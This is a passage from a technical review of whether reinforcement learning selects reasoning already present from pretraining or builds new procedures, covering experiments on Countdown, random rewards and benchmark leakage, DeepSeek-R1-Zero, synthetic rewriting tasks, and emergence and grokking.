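To explain the difference, Gandhi and colleagues used another language model to look for four habits in the written solutions: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four substantially more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. As Qwen's accuracy rose, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama rarely did either at any point. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed more of the habits than the small one, but still backtracked little.

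Since Qwen and Llama differ in many ways, the researchers then briefly trained Llama on Countdown solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed the habits, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama improved as much as Qwen. When they instead used examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text of the same length, Llama's score stayed at 30–35%, so longer output alone did not produce the improvement.

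Llama did just as well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so it evidently did not need correct solutions to copy. The examples gave it a way of searching, and the rewards then determined which parts it kept. When the examples contained all four habits, checking and backtracking became more frequent during reinforcement learning, while setting subgoals and working backwards became rarer.

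Examples from Countdown might help only with Countdown, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They searched OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the habits, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite these as questions with reasoning and answers. After further pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text, Llama again kept up with Qwen. Llama improved little after training on the same amount of text from pages without the habits, which the larger model had also rewritten. The format and the larger model's writing style are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

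These experiments support the selection view more directly than Karan and Du's because they change the starting habits and keep the reinforcement learning the same. But they used only one game, 250 updates and four sampled answers per question, so they cannot show that Llama would never have developed backtracking by itself. Training also changed more than how often Qwen used its habits. Early on, Qwen wrote out its checks, as in "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another without comment until it found one that worked.

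### Random rewards

In June 2025, an experiment seemed to show that the rewards themselves hardly matter. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct reward with progressively worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained:

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
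| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so if training with one can produce almost three quarters of the usual gain, the ability must already have been in the model.

Shao and colleagues identified one habit that training had strengthened. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 61% of solutions with code and 28% of those without. After training with random rewards, the share with code rose to about 96%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the gain. When the researchers instead made every answer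 begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose by 15 points without further training.

The effect depended on the model. The same prompt cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and random rewards left the performance of Llama models and the open model OLMo2 about the same or made it worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) later found that such rewards could help a Llama model, but only on two types of task.

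Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on the gain from a single update, to explain why random rewards push a model in a particular direction even though the advantages average zero. With a typical setting, rewards stop pushing a token's probability up once it is 20% above its old value, and penalties stop pushing it down once it is 20% below. Outside this band, only pushes back towards the old value remain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with probability 0.85. The top of its band would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping can therefore only push this token up, which strengthens what the model was already likely to write.

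When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs still rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes their explanation, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that strong models benefit because they give fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, considers the question open.

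### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues found a more damaging explanation: MATH-500 had evidently leaked into Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. When they gave models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none.

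They then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards it was unstable and gained little or nothing, and its performance collapsed when they rewarded errors. Shao and colleagues' own data show a similar pattern on AIME 2025, which took place after the models' training data ended. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

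Format accounted for another part of the gain. Developers usually wrap questions in a chat template, fixed text that marks who is speaking. Qwen's base models scored much lower with the template than without it, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the improvement on MATH-500 only brought the model back to its score without a template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen that switch it to memorised answers under such training. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues themselves warn that large gains from random rewards need not reflect real improvements in ability.

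The leak also casts doubt on Karan and Du's MATH-500 result. The model assigns memorised solutions a high probability, so sharpening would make them more likely to appear. The doubt applies less to their gains on HumanEval and GPQA, because Wu and colleagues audited only mathematics benchmarks.

Memorisation does not explain everything, however. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning, with newly generated arithmetic problems, to copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in pretraining. Random rewards produced large but erratic gains on some copies from the last phase of pretraining, which uses selected, more task-focused text. On the first copy from that phase, accuracy rose by 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs produced most of the rise. Across the 12 copies from that phase, the average change ranged from −11.8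 to +26.8 points.

Such gains may have little to do with reasoning. Mao and colleagues also trained a model with random rewards on prompts that kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem but replaced the problem itself with random tokens. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. A model cannot learn arithmetic from such prompts, but it can learn to respond more consistently when asked for a solution. Mao and colleagues accept that the cause could be as superficial as a better way of producing answers.

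Their results with correct rewards are more useful to the selection view. An early copy of OLMo-2, saved after 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 percentage points. A copy from the end of the main phase, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, started with a success rate of only 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. The architecture, problems and rewards were the same, so the difference came from pretraining. But the initial success rate poorly predicts what training can achieve. Two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The reweighting formula depends only on p and β, so it could explain this difference only if the two copies' rare successes were distributed very differently across the problems.

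The claim that almost any reward is enough held mainly for problems that Qwen had seen before, so the selection view should drop it. Countdown and OLMo-2 still provide good evidence that pretraining decides how much a model gains from correct rewards, but neither experiment shows that a trained model can do only what its base model could. On Wu and colleagues' random arithmetic, Qwen trained with correct rewards beat the best of 16 attempts by its base model, though 16 attempts are too few to find rare successes.

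### Where the reasoning comes from in the data

If pretraining supplies the reasoning, it should be possible to identify some of the training texts it came from. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for such texts in a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data of two models made by Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or linear equations.

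Ruis and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate from gradients how the probability of an answer would change if a document counted slightly more or less in training. For each question, they ranked all 5 million documents by this estimate. Retraining the model without a document would measure its importance directly, but doing so millions of times would take far too much computation.

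For factual questions, the models drew on different documents for each one, and the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared in the 500 most influential documents, even when they occurred elsewhere in the sample. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to other slope questions with different numbers. For most slope questions, the 100 or so most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in a formula or in code. Code was strongly overrepresented among the influential documents for all the mathematical tasks.

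This suggests that the models had learned procedures from many documents and could apply them to new numbers, as the selection view requires. However, the method relies on many approximations, and it measures influence on the probability of a text, which is only a proxy for influence on whether the answer is correct. Ruis and colleagues checked this link in a smaller setting, where removing the most influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retraining lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random. Another limitation is that the questions were very easy, and the models could already answer at least 80% of such questions reliably. A document that explains slopes may teach a model to calculate slopes without teaching it to plan a long proof or notice a mistake.

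Later work has tested the role of procedures by adding procedurally generated data to training. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained networks on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) used such data as a brief warm-up before ordinary pretraining on language, code or mathematics, and found benefits in several of these domains, including with larger models. The sequences contain no facts about the world, so the networks could not have improved by memorising answers from them.

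## The case that reinforcement learning builds new procedures

A network that learns some procedures in pretraining may still learn others in reinforcement learning, as the construction view holds. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and described in *Nature* that September.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate sample answers because human examples might have limited the methods it could find, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. They prompted the model to reason before answering but did not specify how to reason. The rewards for correctness and format had equal weight.

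During 10,400 training updates, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per problem. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, with more checking and more alternative approaches. DeepSeek counted five to seven times as many words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" at the end of training as at the start. In the middle of an algebra problem, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues conclude that nobody has to teach a model how to solve problems, and that it develops the strategies itself if "we simply provide it with the right incentives".

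*DeepSeek-R1*, a longer account of the same work, includes details that make the change look less dramatic. The word "wait" was rare or occasional for most of the training and became much more frequent after about update 8,000. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of answers jumped. The higher limit may explain part of the change. The list of reflective words also includes "but" and "however", which become more common in any text as it gets longer.

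DeepSeek also acknowledges that DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data contained a great deal of step-by-step reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's own explanation, which is very close to the selection view, is that this exposure let the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then identified and improved the good ones.

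### Aha moments in the base model

Two months after the release, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base itself in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave it 500 competition mathematics questions and searched its answers for self-correction, using a list of keywords and a second language model as a cross-check. They found a fair amount, including "Aha! I can use this" in one answer and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." in another. R1-Zero corrected itself more often than the base model, so training seems to have strengthened a behaviour that was already there.

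Self-correction did not reliably go with better answers. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes corrected itself, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers with self-correction to those without. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with self-correction were no more accurate. Self-correction could still be useful, because a model may correct itself mostly when its first attempt is going badly.

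They also found that the average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, or about eightfold. If DeepSeek's count of reflective words rose only five- to sevenfold, R1-Zero may not have reflected more per line than at the start. However, the two figures come from different sets of answers, so the comparison is rough.

Part of the growth in length may come from the update rule. In its original form, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by the number of tokens in it. In the earlier example, where two of eight answers were correct, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Each token in a 100-token wrong answer therefore gets a push of −0.0058, while each token in a 1,000-token one gets −0.00058. Training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025)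 derives the same effect and finds that models write longer answers when their training includes wrong answers as well as correct ones.

Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen base model with ordinary GRPO and with a corrected version that doesn't divide by length or standard deviation. Answers became longer under both rules as rewards rose. Under ordinary GRPO they kept getting longer after rewards had begun to level off. The corrected version largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter on test problems, and the model trained with it reasoned roughly as well. The divisions therefore explain some of the extra length but not all of it. Several widely used PPO programs also divided by length, so attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result with them could show the same spurious growth.

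It is less clear that the bias affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a single unit and does not divide by its length, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat DeepSeek's training run.

Their findings make the aha moment poor evidence for the construction view, but do not show what else changed while the model's AIME score rose by 62 points. DeepSeek-V3-Base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and nobody can check them all to find out which methods they included. A cleaner test needs a model whose whole training history is known.

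### Shortcuts in a game of letters

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) generated all the pretraining data for a small transformer themselves. The data consist of strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. Each of 20 letters can expand into one or more fixed strings, and each of these strings can contract back into its letter. For example, if *a* expands into *qs*, *q* into *nd*, and *s* into *iq*, then *ndiq* contracts into *qiq*, then into *qs*, and finally into *a*.

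Pretraining used chains of random expansions and contractions that applied one rule per step. For reinforcement learning, the researchers expanded a single letter into a longer word, and the model had to contract the word back into that letter. The reward was 1 if the model's steps were in the right format, followed on from each other and ended with the right letter, whether or not each step obeyed the rules.

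The model could write at most 256 tokens, which is enough for a solution with one rule per step at difficulty 1. At difficulty 2 such a solution is one step too long, and each further level adds another step. The model must therefore take shortcuts to solve the harder problems. It can merge successive steps into what Abdulsalam and colleagues call a macro, for instance by turning *nds* directly into *a*. It can carry out independent steps at the same time, for instance by turning *ndiq* directly into *qs*. Or it can write a step that no combination of rules allows. Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could classify every step the model wrote.

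The pretrained model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, with 16 problems at each of five difficulty levels. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning on levels 1 to 3, the model could solve problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts.

The model learned to do this in phases. At first, training mainly made it better at applying single rules. Macros began to spread after about 5,000 updates and had overtaken single-rule contractions by about update 12,500, while parallel steps spread later. The model discovered new macros fastest at around update 10,000. By the end, most of the macros it used had appeared at earlier checkpoints, so it was drawing on a stock of methods it had built up rather than finding a new lucky shortcut each time.

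The limit on length makes this result less striking, because with a higher limit the pretrained model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time. The experiment still shows that training can produce shorter procedures than any in the pretraining data, which is more than we would expect on the selection view.

### Why copying correct answers worked less well

Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers from the model, discards the wrong ones, and trains the model to predict the tokens of the correct ones. Both methods used the same problems, number of samples and reward. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving it, especially on the hardest problems.

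The model trained by rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, but a large share of them were invalid. An invalid step can appear in an answer that ends with the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then copies it along with everything else. GRPO also uses the wrong answers. Suppose n of the G answers to a problem are correct, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the correct answers and k⁻ of the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, GRPO pushes the use of this step up or down according to the sign of

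k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two correct answers and four of six wrong ones, the difference between the two rates is 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17, and GRPO makes the shortcut less common.

Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and very small updates, rejection fine-tuning would push the model in the same direction as policy gradient, which fits rejection fine-tuning's good start. The difference comes from small samples, here only four answers per problem, where a few chance features of the correct answers can have a lasting effect.

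### What pretraining had to supply

Reinforcement learning did not produce macros from every pretrained model. The researchers varied a weight that set how likely the random chains were to include a contraction whenever one was possible. If three expansions and one contraction are possible, the next step is a contraction with probability 1/4 at a weight of 1 and 4/7 at a weight of 4. At higher weights, macros appeared earlier and more often during reinforcement learning. At low weights, the model never reliably developed them.

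A higher weight makes contractions more common in the data and makes them follow one another more often. To separate the two effects, Abdulsalam and colleagues made a further data set with about as many contractions as at a weight of 2, but fewer uninterrupted runs of them. A model pretrained on this data behaved much like the model with a weight of 1. The number of contractions in the pretraining data evidently mattered less than whether they came in sequence.

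This agrees with the best evidence for the selection view, the experiments on Countdown and on copies of OLMo-2, in which pretraining largely determined how much reinforcement learning could achieve. But the pretraining data contained no macros, only runs of the steps the model later made them from.

### The same test on a language model

Each macro in the letter game is a fixed string, so the model might have memorised a list of rewarded strings. To rule this out, Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test by having Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, simplify circuits of logic gates. For example, B XOR B is always false, and A XOR false is the same as A, so A XOR (B XOR B) simplifies to A in two steps, or in one step with a macro.

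The researchers replaced the names of the operations with arbitrary symbols and changed the variable names from problem to problem. They first fine-tuned the model on solutions that removed one operation at a time, then trained it using GRPO with a reward for the final answer. Again, a length limit meant that the model needed shortcuts to solve the harder problems.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 problems that were short enough to solve one operation at a time. On the four harder levels, it rarely succeeded even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of these levels within 16 attempts. Every successful solution at these levels contained at least one valid macro, and none contained an invalid step.

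Abdulsalam and colleagues then examined which kinds of macro the model could use. Two kinds had been necessary for some training problems, and the model applied them correctly in all 42 test circuits where they were possible, with different variables each time. It also applied a related macro, which turns X OR (Y XOR Y) into X, in 7 of 9 circuits, although no training problem had required it. It did not use the absorption law, which simplifies (X AND Y) OR X to X, in any of the 11 circuits where it would have worked.

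Qwen3-4B's pretraining data almost certainly covered Boolean algebra, so this test controls for prior exposure less well than the letter game does. But absorption is a standard textbook rule, so it might have been expected to appear too if GRPO had mainly been recovering textbook knowledge. Instead, the model seems to have extended what it practised to closely related cases.

### Combining two functions

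Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a different design to study a similar question in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They asked whether reinforcement learning can teach a model that already knows two functions to apply one to the result of the other. They wrote 25 short functions with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. One function removes repeated neighbouring characters, so *aab* becomes *ab*. Another puts brackets around every character. The order matters, because removing repeats from *aab* and then adding brackets gives «a»«b», while adding brackets first gives «a»«a»«b», which has no repeated neighbouring characters to remove.

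In the first stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned all 25 functions one at a time. It generated its training solutions with the definitions in view, but the researchers removed the definitions before fine-tuning the model on them, so it had to remember what each name stood for. In the second stage, the model practised with some of the functions, and the researchers tested it on combinations of the others. They compared three kinds of practice:

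| Second stage of training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The last model also reached about 15% on combinations of four functions, compared with 1% before, and had some success with five, although it was never trained on combinations of more than two. Neither training on pairs nor reinforcement learning was enough by itself.

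The kinds of errors also changed. Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs of functions, more than half of the model's failures came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function. Afterwards, this mistake disappeared, and most of the remaining failures were errors in carrying out a single function.

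The new ability also carried over to Countdown, the number game in which Gandhi and colleagues studied backtracking. A model that had learned the basic skills of Countdown solved about 17% of problems with three numbers. With reinforcement learning on single string functions it solved about 20%, and with reinforcement learning on both single functions and pairs it solved 35%. None of these models had any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that could combine string functions but had never learned the basic skills of Countdown failed completely.

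Yuan and colleagues' comparison with rejection fine-tuning is weaker than the one in the letter game. Their fine-tuned model went through only six rounds, whereas reinforcement learning used fresh answers throughout, so the two methods differed in more than their use of wrong answers.

Abdulsalam and colleagues point out a more basic problem, which is that Llama may already have learned to combine functions in pretraining. Nested function calls are common in computer code, so it is odd that the model so often ignored them in the test. The first stage, which trained it only on single functions, may have suppressed this ability, and reinforcement learning on pairs may then have partly restored it. Yuan and colleagues' results do not exclude this, although the large gap between reinforcement learning and rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs suggests that simply showing the model pairs again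 would not have been enough.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also supports the claim that models need to practise combinations. The researchers trained models on operations such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one. Reinforcement learning on single operations made the models better at those operations but hardly helped with long sequences, while reinforcement learning on sequences helped with both. The difference was largest on a task that required working through several branches and then merging the results. After practising the separate steps, the models could carry out each one almost perfectly, but their accuracy on larger problems remained close to zero.

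He and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on worked solutions that a program had generated. Fine-tuning did well on problems of the size used in training but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning held up better.

### Does a new combination count as a new procedure?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that solves previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities. A new combination of this kind therefore counts as a new skill by definition. Supporters of the selection view can reply, as they can about the two-chain task, that the model already had all the parts.

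Very little would count as new if new arrangements of old steps did not. A mathematical proof consists of familiar inferences, and every computer program uses the same small set of machine instructions. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare macros to the patterns that chess players learn to recognise as units, and to the lemmas that mathematicians prove once and then reuse. Most people would say that a student who has learned a chess pattern has learned something, even if they already knew how each piece moves.

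A more useful test is how rare a procedure was before training and whether the model can apply it to new cases afterwards. The macros in the letter game were absent from the pretraining data and became a regular part of the model's solutions. The circuit macros worked with new variables, and Yuan and colleagues' model combined functions it had not practised combining. By this test, reinforcement learning produced new procedures, at least in artificial tasks.

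Reinforcement learning can build a new procedure by selecting individual steps. Suppose a hard problem requires four shortcuts, and the model takes each with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. It will take all four about once in 100 million attempts, so in practice training will never reward a solution. But the model will solve an easier problem that requires only one of the shortcuts about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each shortcut to 90%, the model will take all four in 66% of its attempts at the hard problem. Training has only selected steps that the base model already took occasionally, but the base model would almost never have written the whole solution.

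Under either description, ordinary optimisation can explain these results. Yuan et al. and Abdulsalam et al. both used GRPO, a policy gradient method, with a reward for correct answers and no separate mechanism for inventing procedures. The experiments still give the construction view some support, because training produced combinations that were absent from pretraining.

The calculation also suggests that training can build a long procedure only if the model sometimes tries the parts and is rewarded for them. The circuit problems never required absorption, and the model did not learn to use it.

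The basic steps may be harder to find outside artificial tasks. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that reweighting cannot explain all the gains from reinforcement learning, but it also cites contrary evidence from work by Qin and colleagues on mathematical problems. They found that reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable on problems they already knew how to solve, and that weak planning held the models back on less familiar ones. In the letter game and the string tasks, the researchers chose the basic steps in advance and made sure that the model knew them. The evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a model to work out the steps for itself is much weaker.

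## The case that reasoning is an emergent property

In the letter game, macros began to spread only after about 5,000 updates, and nobody could have worked out that number just by reading the update rule. On the emergence view, reasoning in general is like this. The strength of this claim depends on what "emergent" means, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "emergent"

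People sometimes call an ability emergent simply because nobody programmed it. Reasoning in language models is emergent in this sense, but so is everything else that neural networks learn, including how to tell cats from dogs in photographs.

In research on language models, "emergent" more often means that an ability appears abruptly as models grow or train for longer. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) surveys around 100 papers, and *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) points out that most of them use the word this way.

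Physicists and biologists usually call a property emergent if it allows a simpler description at a higher level, whether or not it appears abruptly. For example, an engineer can use bulk quantities such as pressure to work out how water flows through a pipe, without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule.

Some philosophers discuss a much stronger sense of emergence, in which nobody could deduce the property even from complete knowledge of the parts and the laws they follow. This is hard to defend for a language model, because its developers have every parameter and arithmetic rule and can reproduce any output by rerunning the program with the same random numbers. Neither Krakauer and colleagues nor the researchers who reported abrupt abilities claim this kind of emergence for language models, and the claims that people do defend concern abruptness and higher-level description.

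### What a claim of emergence must show

Krakauer and colleagues say that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold: a new organisation as components are added, a rapid change of phase, compressed internal representations, new basic units for encoding regularities, and skills that carry over to different tasks. In every case, researchers must also identify a small number of higher-level variables that predict the system's behaviour without the underlying details.

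A jump in a test score does not meet this standard. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last control loop is in place and then work perfectly, but we would not say that anything had emerged.

Training makes the standard harder to meet. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or selected its atoms to do so. In a language model, training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous amount of human writing. Krakauer and colleagues call the first case "knowledge-out" and the second "knowledge-in". The more structure the text already contained, the less is left to emerge, and only examining the inside of the network can settle how much structure the model developed itself. For example, DeepSeek did not reward backtracking, which makes it look like the voltage in quartz, but DeepSeek-V3-Base had been trained on plenty of text in which people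 change their minds.

One of the best candidates for emergence is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which is much more compact than the list of moves. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the case unproven, because later work described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb and because the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

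They also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving a wide range of problems with a few compact, reusable ideas. A calculator has many capabilities but cannot adapt its rules to a new purpose, and in 2025 they saw no proof that language models were fundamentally different. That comparison is much less convincing since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no calculator could have helped with in the same way. But their definition concerns how efficiently a system solves problems, and a proof does not show how efficient the search for it was.

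### Abrupt jumps in test scores

The dispute over abruptness began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it. On many benchmarks, accuracy stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. In an example that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

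In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the choice of score can create the jump. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. Some of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list improved gradually when scored with partial credit.

The reason is that probabilities multiply. If a problem takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently with probability q, and one mistake ruins the answer, then the model succeeds with probability q¹⁰:

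| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | All ten steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 3% |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.85 | 8.5 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

The middle column rises in a straight line, while the last column stays almost flat at first and then rises sharply. With longer problems, the rise comes later and is steeper. A model with 95% accuracy per step solves a 100-step problem 0.6% of the time, and one with 99% accuracy per step solves it 37% of the time.

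The same arithmetic makes the addition scores much less surprising. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 points for each doubling in size between the first two models and about 13 points between the last two, so by this measure progress did not speed up. The calculation is rough, since many of the answers have four digits and one carrying mistake can make two digits wrong. The large gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters also makes the jump look more sudden than it may have been.

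A habit such as checking could also seem to transform a model, because small gains in accuracy compound over many steps. If a model gets 90% of steps right and catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 95%, and its success rate on ten-step problems rises from 35% to 60%.

The reply by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that a model's score can jump even when the model itself improves gradually. But the jump is still real for people who use the model, since a proof with nine valid steps out of ten is not a proof. The reply also does not let researchers predict when a model will solve ten-step problems. For that, they would need to know in advance what the steps are and how accuracy on each will grow, which is much harder than finding a smooth score afterwards. Wei and colleagues, and Berti and colleagues, have also questioned whether the result applies to all the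 reported jumps.

Another explanation is that larger models are just better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions. A small model may fail a test because it does not correctly identify the task. A single, fairly predictable improvement would then appear as many separate emergent abilities.

### Memorising first and generalising later

Some abrupt improvements do come with a change inside the network. The clearest examples concern inferences that the model makes without writing out the steps, like the one from *Emma* to its author's birthplace. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studied two-step inferences of this kind, in which the model has to connect two facts without mentioning the link between them (here, Jane Austen).

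They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial world of 2,000 entities. Each entity had 20 random relations to others, which gives 40,000 stated facts and about 800,000 possible two-step inferences. They trained the model on all the stated facts and some of the inferences, and tested it on other inferences from the same facts. For 5% of the stated facts, the training data included the fact itself but no inferences that used it.

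After about 14,000 updates, the model answered over 99% of the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new inferences had never exceeded 9.2%. The model had apparently memorised the answers. Most developers would stop there, but Wang and colleagues continued for about 50 times as many updates, and accuracy on new inferences rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

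To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues replaced the network's activity at one point with its activity on a different question and checked whether the answer changed. At the end of training, the lower layers found the linking entity, and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. At the start of the long delay before the model generalised, the linking entity was already present in the middle of the network but had very little influence on the answer, and this influence grew as the model began to generalise.

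Two circuits can therefore produce the right answers on the training data. One stores every inference separately, while the other stores the facts and uses the same two lookups for every question. The difference in how much they must store depends on φ, the ratio of inferred to stated facts in training. With N stated facts, excluding those set aside, the memorising circuit must store N × (1 + φ) items. The shared circuit needs at most 2N, with one copy of the facts in the lower layers for the first lookup and another in the upper layers for the second. In the main experiment N was 38,000 and φ was 7.2, so the memorising circuit had to store about 312,000 items and the shared circuit at most 76,000.

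Once both circuits fit the data, the training loss hardly distinguishes between them, but weight decay favours the one that needs less storage. Weight decay is a standard addition to the update rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if the gradient keeps restoring it. At Wang and colleagues' settings, and assuming a constant learning rate, each update shrinks a parameter by one part in 100,000. A parameter that nothing restored would lose only 13% of its value in the first 14,000 updates, but more than 99.9% in 700,000. This suggests why the change took so long, although the real process is more complicated than the decay of unused parameters.

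Some tests also supported the explanation. The model generalised sooner with stronger weight decay and with a higher ratio of inferred to stated facts (φ). At φ = 18, it reached 96.7% on new inferences before it had finished fitting the training data, though training at that ratio already included roughly 95% of the inferences it could have included. Enlarging the world while keeping φ fixed made no real difference, which suggests that the mix of data mattered more than the amount, as it did in the convergence theorems.

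Even after two million updates, the model never learned to combine facts it had seen only in isolation. The shared circuit explains this failure because the upper layers store only facts that have served as the second step of an inference, so they have no copy of the isolated facts. A network that used the same layers twice would not need a second copy.

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (January 2026) qualifies this picture. It examines transformers that reuse their parameters across layers, and finds that they follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking. On this view, the path is present early, and the long training gradually connects memorised facts to it. Grokking and the formation of the shared circuit can also each occur without the other. These findings fit Wang and colleagues' observation that the linking entity was present from the beginning, but make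 their account of one circuit replacing another less general.

### Jumps in larger and more realistic models

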